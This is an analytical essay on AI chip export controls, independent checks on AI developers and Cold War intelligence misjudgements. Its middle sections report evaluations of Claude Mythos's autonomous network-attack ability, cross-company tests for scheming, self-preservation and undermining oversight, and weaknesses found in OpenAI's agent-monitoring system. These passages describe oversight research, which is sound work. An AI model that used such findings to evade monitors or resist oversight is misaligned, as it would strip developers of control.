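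In July Kratsios had also said that Moonshot used Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Renting such chips abroad was not clearly illegal at the time. The Commerce Department had said in earlier guidance that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November the department issued a rule against such rentals and said the ban had existed since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

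Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Chips for Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries also need a licence, unless they are for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the official reason, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American cloud companies could gain customers from the exemption. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, though Nvidia expects other buyers to make up for it. Lower estimates of Huawei's output strengthen the case for the rule, because they imply that Chinese developers would have little to replace the rented chips with.

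Outsiders have since found some technical evidence that Chinese developers used restricted chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting they were trained on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Other researchers can repeat the analysis because the models' files are public. Researchers cannot tell from the patterns whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

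### The same claim for opposite policies

In January 2025 Amodei argued that DeepSeek's progress made export controls more important. Huang concluded from China's progress that the controls had failed and had mainly deprived American companies of customers. They agreed that China was close behind, and each wanted the policy that would help his own company.

Measuring the lag more precisely would not settle their argument, because the argument depends on how far behind China would be without the controls, which nobody can observe. A six-month lag could mean that the controls are working, if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up, or that they do nothing, if the lag would have been six months anyway. Evidence about chips is more useful. DeepSeek's chief executive complained about the chip ban, which supports Amodei's side, although the executive had an interest in seeing the ban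 lifted.

People have also drawn opposite conclusions about Huawei. Kessler told Congress in 2025 that China was catching up in chips and that America should not relax. In December, officials treated Huawei's strength as a reason to sell the H200. The accusation that Chinese developers distill American models can also support opposite policies. If they depend on copying, as Bessent suggested, cutting off their access to American models would hurt them badly, and chip exports would matter less. But the more computing power a developer has, the more it can do with copied data, so the accusation can also support tighter limits on chips.

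### The case for acting before the evidence is complete

Officials who wait for proof may act too late. Nobody can recall a chip after delivery, and a model that anyone can download stays available even if investigators later prove that its developer copied it. Some evidence has to stay secret because publishing it would reveal how the agencies got it. While officials wait, a company that is diverting chips can set up new subsidiaries. Philip Luck, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared the Entity List to a game of whack-a-mole and thought the long gap in new listings was probably letting American technology reach adversaries.

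How much proof officials need depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a company is guilty, H the harm done if officials leave a guilty company alone, and C the harm done if they punish an innocent one. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + H).

If leaving a guilty company alone is four times as harmful as punishing an innocent one, officials should act once they are more than 20 per cent sure. Suppose they start at 10 per cent. An accusation from a competitor, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, takes them to about 12 per cent, which is not enough. Independent evidence with a ratio of 3 takes them to 25 per cent. So officials can be justified in acting on incomplete evidence and still be wrong to act on an interested party's word alone. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

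Officials can easily underestimate the harm from a mistaken listing. China has threatened countermeasures over both the distillation accusations and the November rule, and a mistaken listing could provoke them just as a correct one could. A mistaken listing also harms suppliers and customers who did nothing wrong, and the accused company may have no way to answer evidence it cannot see. In late October a federal judge ruled for Alibaba and blocked some restrictions that followed when the Pentagon named it a supporter of the Chinese military.

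These harms are smaller when a measure is easy to reverse. Pausing a licence for 60 days while investigators look at a data centre's customer records does less damage to an innocent company than blacklisting it indefinitely, so officials need less evidence to justify the pause. Allowing exports is harder to undo. The government can stop further H200 shipments, but Chinese companies can keep using the chips they have already received.

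## Claude Mythos Preview and independent checks on developers

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Few outsiders could test that claim at the time. A British government institute published its own tests later that month, and in the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. So far, rivals have learned a fair amount about each other's models from outside checks, but much less about each other's precautions.

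### What Anthropic claimed and who could check it

Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of a programme to repair important software, that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The company also wrote that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

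Anthropic described three examples, all of which the software's maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had missed despite running the faulty line of code five million times. The third was a combination of flaws in Linux that could give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

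For many of the flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from its description of the flaw. Even a tiny change to the description would produce a different string, so when Anthropic releases the description, readers can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company already had it in April. The hash does not show whether the model found the flaw by itself or how serious the flaw is.

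Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. One direct rival, Google, could therefore use the model for defensive work on its own systems. OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not listed as launch partners. Investors and most officials had to rely on Anthropic's account and on the few flaws it had described. A programmer could confirm that those flaws were real, but not that there were thousands more. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the rest, because details of an unfixed flaw help attackers.

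### Responses to the warning

Some experts accepted the warning before anyone had tested it independently. Willison (2026) published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* on the day of the announcement. JPMorganChase took part, so at least one large bank thought the model worth using, but a bank would want to find flaws in its software even if Anthropic had exaggerated. OpenAI suggested to its investors that a shortage of computing power had influenced the decision to limit the release.

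Sceptics could point out that the warning was also good advertising. Calling a product too powerful to sell makes it sound very desirable, and Anthropic had already set prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for partners who used up their free credits. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* raised this suspicion in its headline. Testing the model could settle more than arguing about Anthropic's motives.

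Governments thought they needed independent verification whichever side was right, according to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Anthropic was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials, and it gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access. The institute was well placed to test Mythos independently because it had been running cyber tests on AI models since 2023 and could compare it with earlier ones.

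Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that about 150 more organisations would get access to the model. Because the partners did the scanning, the total is better evidence than Anthropic's own count in April, but the public still got the number from Anthropic. In October the company opened its most capable models, including a later version of Mythos, to security professionals who apply and qualify.

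### The British test

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. UC Today notes that on easier tasks it did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

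The second test is a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Models that perform similarly on short tasks can differ widely on a long one, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose each step has the same chance of success, independent of the others. A model with a 90 per cent chance at each step would finish all 32 steps in about 3 per cent of its attempts. At 96.3 per cent per step it would finish in 30 per cent of attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.3), and at 98.4 per cent it would finish in 60 per cent. Real steps differ in difficulty, so this only roughly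 explains why Mythos stood out on the long test.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's report that the newer Mythos also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. In February the institute had estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, both companies' models were well ahead of that trend, but it was unclear whether the trend had changed or this was a single jump.

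Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. By the usual 95 per cent standard, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and 6 in 10 with about 26 to 88 per cent. So the newer Mythos may have been no better at the first simulation than the old one or GPT-5.5. Its success at the second simulation is a stronger sign of progress.

The simulations were also easier than many real targets. They had no human defenders and lacked common defensive software, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but did not know whether well-defended ones would stop it. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* presented that uncertainty as a negative finding,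 stating that Mythos "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", although nobody had tested it on any.

| Anthropic's claim in April | Evidence from outside by early June | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos can find and exploit flaws by itself | 3 of 10 complete attacks in the simulation | Supported for weakly defended networks |
| It is a leap beyond earlier models | 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 | Supported for long attacks, less so for short tasks |
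| It surpasses all but the most skilled people | 73 per cent on expert tasks, with no people taking the same test | Untested |
| It has found thousands of serious flaws | Fixes for the published examples, and partners' totals as Anthropic reported them | Mostly unchecked |
| Other developers will soon have similar abilities | GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 attacks in May | Supported |

The GPT-5.5 result weakens the impression that Mythos was far more capable than any other model. It also suggests that Anthropic could achieve less by restricting access, since attackers denied Mythos might soon have found a comparable model elsewhere. Anthropic had foreseen this and argued that defenders needed a head start. The results suggest that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was short.

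For OpenAI, the institute's results were far more useful than Anthropic's announcement because they came from a body with no model to sell and placed both companies' models on the same scale. A test like this helps a developer judge whether a rival's model has crossed a safety framework's capability threshold, but not whether the rival's safeguards are weaker.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

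In 2025 the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results on 27 August, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. They looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation, and abilities that could undermine human oversight. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its own models that would have interfered with the tests.

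Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned with people's intentions as its own models. It had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially over misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were good at prioritizing the right instructions but less good at resisting jailbreaks. On tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users or developers, they did very well or very badly depending on the test.

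Anthropic's praise for o3 deserves more weight than its criticism of GPT-4o, because a company has little reason to flatter a competitor. The exchange also subjected each company's models to tests the company had not designed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as explaining that no single team "can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone".

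Each tester chose its own tests and wrote its own report, so the company under examination had less influence than in most of the later arrangements. But the testers could examine only the behavior of released models, not unreleased models, training methods or security. The results were also already becoming outdated by the day of publication, because both companies had released newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were not part of the exchange.

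### Outside testers and the developer's consent

Government institutes and private evaluators can see models before release, but only if the developer lets them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the American and British institutes and several private laboratories had helped check key risks, and that outside testers received early versions and launch candidates of o3. OpenAI reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", so it decided what was relevant. The British institute published its own results on Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's customers and rivals did not have to rely on Anthropic's summary.

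Private evaluators have had less freedom. The non-profit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, so an unfavourable version might never have been published.

METR had come closer to a common check on rivals earlier that year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it assessed how much risk AI companies' own agents posed inside those companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A single assessor with this access can apply one standard to all four companies' models, which no competitor can do from outside.

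Better access does not ensure that a test predicts how a model will behave elsewhere. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubted that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, told NPR that accuracy was falling as evaluators moved from single models to groups of agents.

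### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. In principle, an assessor can find out how a company trains its models and whether it keeps its safety promises, which nobody can learn by testing a finished product. Anthropic promised to admit embedded assessors in September 2026, as the first step of Amodei's plan to slow the industry, and Altman then promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

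#### Anthropic

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's" but acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic is paying for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which evaluators argued that an embedded assessor should have no other significant business with the company it examines. An assessor with a valuable contract may be reluctant to publish bad news, even if nobody asks it to withhold anything.

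The most informative findings so far came from a separate METR project that began before Amodei's promise. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed its researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"), METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but considered that share very uncertain.

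Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because they had answered informal polls without much thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also had information missing from Anthropic's published documents. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure by including unreleased Anthropic models.

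Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap. That is a serious argument, but a company could use it to hide almost anything about its research. METR partly made up for the redactions by listing the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

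Rivals still learned a good deal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR described three unreleased models, whose training had finished between July and October. OpenAI could conclude from METR's report that Anthropic was further ahead of its public products than it looked. METR meant to make the risk visible, but in the race models discussed earlier, such news can make a competitor less careful. The finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for slower progress, but investors might have welcomed it, so Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish it is only moderate evidence of candour.

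#### OpenAI

OpenAI tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood Research. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organization examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some of the technical staff, but an escort accompanied them and their devices never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, and that OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected safeguards in use. The researchers had not verified the fixes.

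OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not disclose those redactions. A rival could therefore learn that OpenAI's monitoring had been weaker than OpenAI thought, but not how much weaker, or whether the monitoring had improved by the time the summary appeared on 22 October.

Both companies then negotiated over the right to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, although both had promised evaluators editorial freedom the month before. Anthropic said that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new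 evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months, and only staff whom OpenAI has approved |
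| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a broader review of monitoring still to be agreed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks, and no publishing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the fullest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read their raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI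 may ask for redactions. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so it will know things about OpenAI's unreleased models that OpenAI's competitors and the public will not.

Apollo has a team of six. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. The rules are stricter for conversations with employees, which Apollo can publish information from only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined.

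Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Transluce describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's, so the critics are right on this point, whatever the value of the work.

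In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thought the assessors were well chosen and the projects worthwhile, but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A rival would need that information before deciding whether OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than its own.

Narrow access limits how much even a favourable report should reassure anyone. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI is careful. An assessor would give a careful company a clean report 95 per cent of the time. If the assessor sees so little that 70 per cent of careless companies would also get one, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, and a clean report raises the rival's estimate only to 58 per cent. With access broad enough to expose most careless companies, so that only 20 per cent of them got a clean report, the ratio would be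 4.75 and the estimate would rise to 83 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

Developers' fear of leaks could make comparisons even harder. According to Reuters, one proposal under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent the kind of common check that METR carried out at four companies in early 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI might then be assessed by separate evaluators with different access, whose reports could not be compared.

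### The White House accord

Other developers have made a less specific promise. In late September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. NPR reports that, without uniform rules, evaluators face a lopsided balance of power and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

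OpenAI presented its November programme as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz found it plausible that the programme satisfies the accord while falling short of what Altman had promised on his own. This matters to a rival that wants to rely on the accord, because one company could comply by hiring a consultant for two weeks and filing the report away, while another could admit a research team for a year and let it publish. Competitors would have to know the terms of each assessment to tell the two apart, and Apollo and Transluce have both secured the right to disclose their terms.

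## The bomber gap, the missile gap and weapons deception

During the Cold War the United States had to judge a rival that let in no outside assessors. In the 1950s US officials wrongly came to believe that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers, and then that it was ahead in missiles. Historians can now compare many of the secret forecasts with the weapons the Soviet Union actually had. They can also study two cases in which the United States deliberately misled the Soviet Union about US weapons, and one in which a huge Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for almost twenty years.

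### The bomber gap

In April 1954 air attachés from the American embassy in Moscow watched a rehearsal for an air show and counted 12 to 20 Bisons, a new long-range jet bomber. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew. At the Aviation Day display on 13 July 1955 the attachés counted 28 Bisons, in groups of ten, nine and nine, and the analysts doubled that number too. In a popular version of the story, ten planes flew past, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more, so there were only 18. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection, that years later some analysts suspected such a trick but that nobody has confirmed it.

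In July 1956 an American U-2 spy plane photographed 30 Bison bombers at an airfield near Leningrad. Analysts estimated the size of the fleet by multiplying that count by the number of Soviet bomber bases, and in November 1957 the official forecast was still more than 600 bombers by the mid-1960s. In fact, the U-2 had photographed every Bison the Soviets had. The airfield probably received new planes from the factory, so it was not representative of the other bases.

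Analysts also studied the Moscow factory. They worked out its floor space from German wartime photographs, assumed two shifts and a second factory, and projected about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American studies had concluded that the Soviets would need about 500 to attack the United States. Most analysts took for granted that the Soviets were preparing such an attack, so the match looked like confirmation.

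Economists at the CIA found the mistake by studying the planes' tail numbers. The Air Force assumed that the factory made Bisons in batches of ten. But the numbers in the attachés' photographs ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, which suggested batches of five. With batches of ten, half of all planes would have had a last digit of 5 or more. To use illustrative sample sizes, the chance of photographing only last digits below 5 would then be 1 in 8 for three planes and 1 in 4,096 for twelve. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small, which was a fair objection at first but grew weaker with each new photograph.

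The Air Force also had a reason to resist, since a large Soviet bomber fleet justified a large American one. Army Intelligence sided with the CIA, and the Army was competing with the Air Force for the same money.

The Soviets built only 93 of the bombers before closing the production line in 1963, and the plane lacked the range to attack much of the United States. The Americans built more than 2,000 B-47 bombers and almost 750 B-52s. They had developed both planes before the 1955 display, so belief in a bomber gap could have affected only how many they built and how fast.

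### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower had asked a committee under Rowan Gaither to study shelters against nuclear attack. On 7 November the committee warned that the Soviets had overtaken the United States in missile technology. Relying on Air Force intelligence, it called for a stronger missile force and a 50 per cent increase in military spending. Five days later the US intelligence agencies jointly forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they hurried.

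Kaplan writes that Air Force Intelligence had reused the number 500 from its bomber forecast and changed only the weapon, from bombers to missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. In June, a CIA paper presented his claim as fact.

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history the CIA has since declassified, compares forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the number that later analysis established.

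| Middle of | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Joint forecast, June 1961 | Army and Navy, June 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | "a few" | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 50–100 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |

The joint forecast of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 and four to five times too high for mid-1963. In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a joint figure. For mid-1961 the CIA expected 150 Soviet launchers, the Air Force 200, and the Army and Navy 50, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memo to a senior CIA official.

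The Army and Navy's low estimate came closest, but few people at the CIA or the Air Force took it seriously. Both services wanted money that would otherwise go to the Air Force. Navy Intelligence also had a poor record, because its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. These were sensible reasons to give the low figure less weight, but they weren't evidence for the high one.

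#### The missing launch sites

The forecasts rested largely on beliefs about what the Soviets wanted. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960) calls the agencies' judgment of Soviet "force goals" the critical feature of the forecast. Evidence against a large programme was already accumulating. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to test 20 to 30 more ICBMs between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August they had tested only 15. CIA analysts calculated that 500 missiles would require up to half a million construction workers, but found no sign of them. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range.

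The Air Force concluded that the agencies were looking in the wrong places. Intelligence officers at its Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, argued that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barns and monasteries. Failed searches could not refute that claim, because its supporters expected them to fail.

How much a failed search should count depends on how likely it was to find the target if the target existed. As an illustration, suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that the Soviets have a large force (odds of 4 to 1). If the photographs had an even chance of revealing such a force, finding nothing halves the odds and leaves the analyst 67 per cent sure. If they had a 95 per cent chance of revealing it, the odds fall to 1 to 5 and the analyst is only 17 per cent sure. The U-2 flights had left large areas unphotographed when they ended in May 1960, after the Soviets shot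 one down. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together.

In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. Better satellite photographs followed that summer. In September the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to their estimate, putting the Soviet long-range force at 10 to 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). But they said the new information strongly supported their estimate of medium-range missiles.

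Penkovsky had also warned that the Soviets would eventually build many ICBMs, and they did. A later estimate, since published by the State Department, put the number of launchers at 205 to 235 in mid-1964. The forecasters had correctly predicted a large force but misjudged when it would arrive.

#### Self-interest or honest error

Historians disagree about why the forecasts were so high. Kaplan emphasises the Air Force's interest in a bigger budget. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas ICBM, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the Soviets had tested many more ICBMs than the six the agency had counted. A committee found nothing to support him and suspected that his sources had included shorter-range missiles. Lanphier was right that a country with only six tests could hardly deploy the forecast 100 ICBMs within a year or two, but he wrongly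 concluded that the CIA had undercounted the tests, when in fact the forecast was too high.

Parkinson and Potter instead blame the overestimates on analysts not knowing that the Soviets had decided to build only a few launchers for their first ICBM, the SS-6, and wait for a better model. The SS-6 was bulky and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, but the Soviets kept testing it, so the analysts reasonably expected them to deploy it widely. This explains why the CIA's forecast was also far too high, even though the CIA had no missiles to buy, but not why the services' forecasts followed their budgets so closely. In June 1961, the Air Force was still predicting 550 launchers for mid-1963.

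Secrecy also stopped some experts from correcting the error. After 1958, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, saw only the Air Force's estimates. Its analysts tested their conclusions against assumptions of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, which they thought were cautiously low. They did not know that some agencies expected 50.

### Spending, forces and the 1960 election

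Eisenhower kept the Gaither committee's report secret, although the press soon learned its conclusions, and he mostly ignored its advice. He had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him more sceptical of the missile gap. Even so, Bird and Bird credit the Soviet successes of 1957, including the ICBM test and Sputnik, with new or faster funding for about a dozen American strategic weapons. Those two achievements were real, so nobody can say how much of the funding resulted from the false forecasts.

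John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Dulles briefed him that July, and historians still argue about whether Kennedy kept making the charge after learning it was false. The official forecast at the time gave the Soviets at least 140 launchers by mid-1961, while American plans in 1957 had called for only 65 Atlas missiles that year. Someone who had heard both numbers could sincerely believe in a gap, but the defence secretary had told Congress in January that there was none. It is hard to show that the issue decided the election, because Kennedy won so narrowly that almost any issue might have.

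The United States did not scale back its plans to match the corrected estimate. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, asked whether the planned missile force rested on an exaggerated estimate and might provoke the Soviets to build more. The administration still settled on 1,200 ICBMs, according to the website Weapons and Warfare. Perhaps the programme had too much momentum to stop, or perhaps its supporters had wanted a large force whatever the Soviets had. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson, who as a senator had led hearings on the gap, said the country had been building things it didn't need to build.

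### Operation Shocker

In 1959 the FBI arranged for Cassidy, an American army sergeant, to meet a Soviet naval attaché it suspected of spying. Cassidy offered to sell secrets. The Soviets were most interested in nerve gas, and he began by giving them genuine information about the American programme, according to Spotter Up's *Operation Shocker*. In the 1960s he started passing them false reports of research into a new nerve agent, which the Americans hoped the Soviets would waste money trying to copy. The genuine information made the deception work, because a source's accurate earlier reports are a reason to trust its later ones.

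The evidence that this spurred Soviet research is weak. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, said only that the operation "may have spurred" the Soviets to produce more lethal chemical and biological agents, according to Lobster's *Cold War Stories*. He was referring to David Wise's book *Cassidy's Run*. Wise implies that the false reports may have led to Novichok, a family of powerful Soviet nerve agents, but *Operation Shocker*, an online encyclopedia article, does not present this as established. The Soviets had been asking about nerve gas before Cassidy misled them, so they might have done the same research anyway. A Soviet order that cited his reports as a reason for the research would be much better evidence.

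The FBI also used a double agent, Dmitri Polyakov, to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing to develop biological weapons, although President Nixon had ended the programme in 1969. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) asks whether American intelligence had been too clever. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, call the deception "a horrendous mistake". They argue that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

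That is a weaker claim than saying that the deception caused the Soviet programme. In *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a report on a talk by Leitenberg, Wellerstein (2012) explains that the Soviets expected the Americans to cheat because they would have done so themselves. American officials realised in the early 1970s that the deception was a bad idea and stopped it, but they had no believable way to take it back, because the Soviets had little reason to trust a denial from a government they already suspected of lying.

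### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty banning biological weapons. Britain wanted the treaty to include verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it. At about the same time, Soviet leaders began a much larger weapons programme that used genetic engineering. It produced twelve agents ready for manufacture, including forms of anthrax and plague, and Soviet factories made hundreds of tons of some of them.

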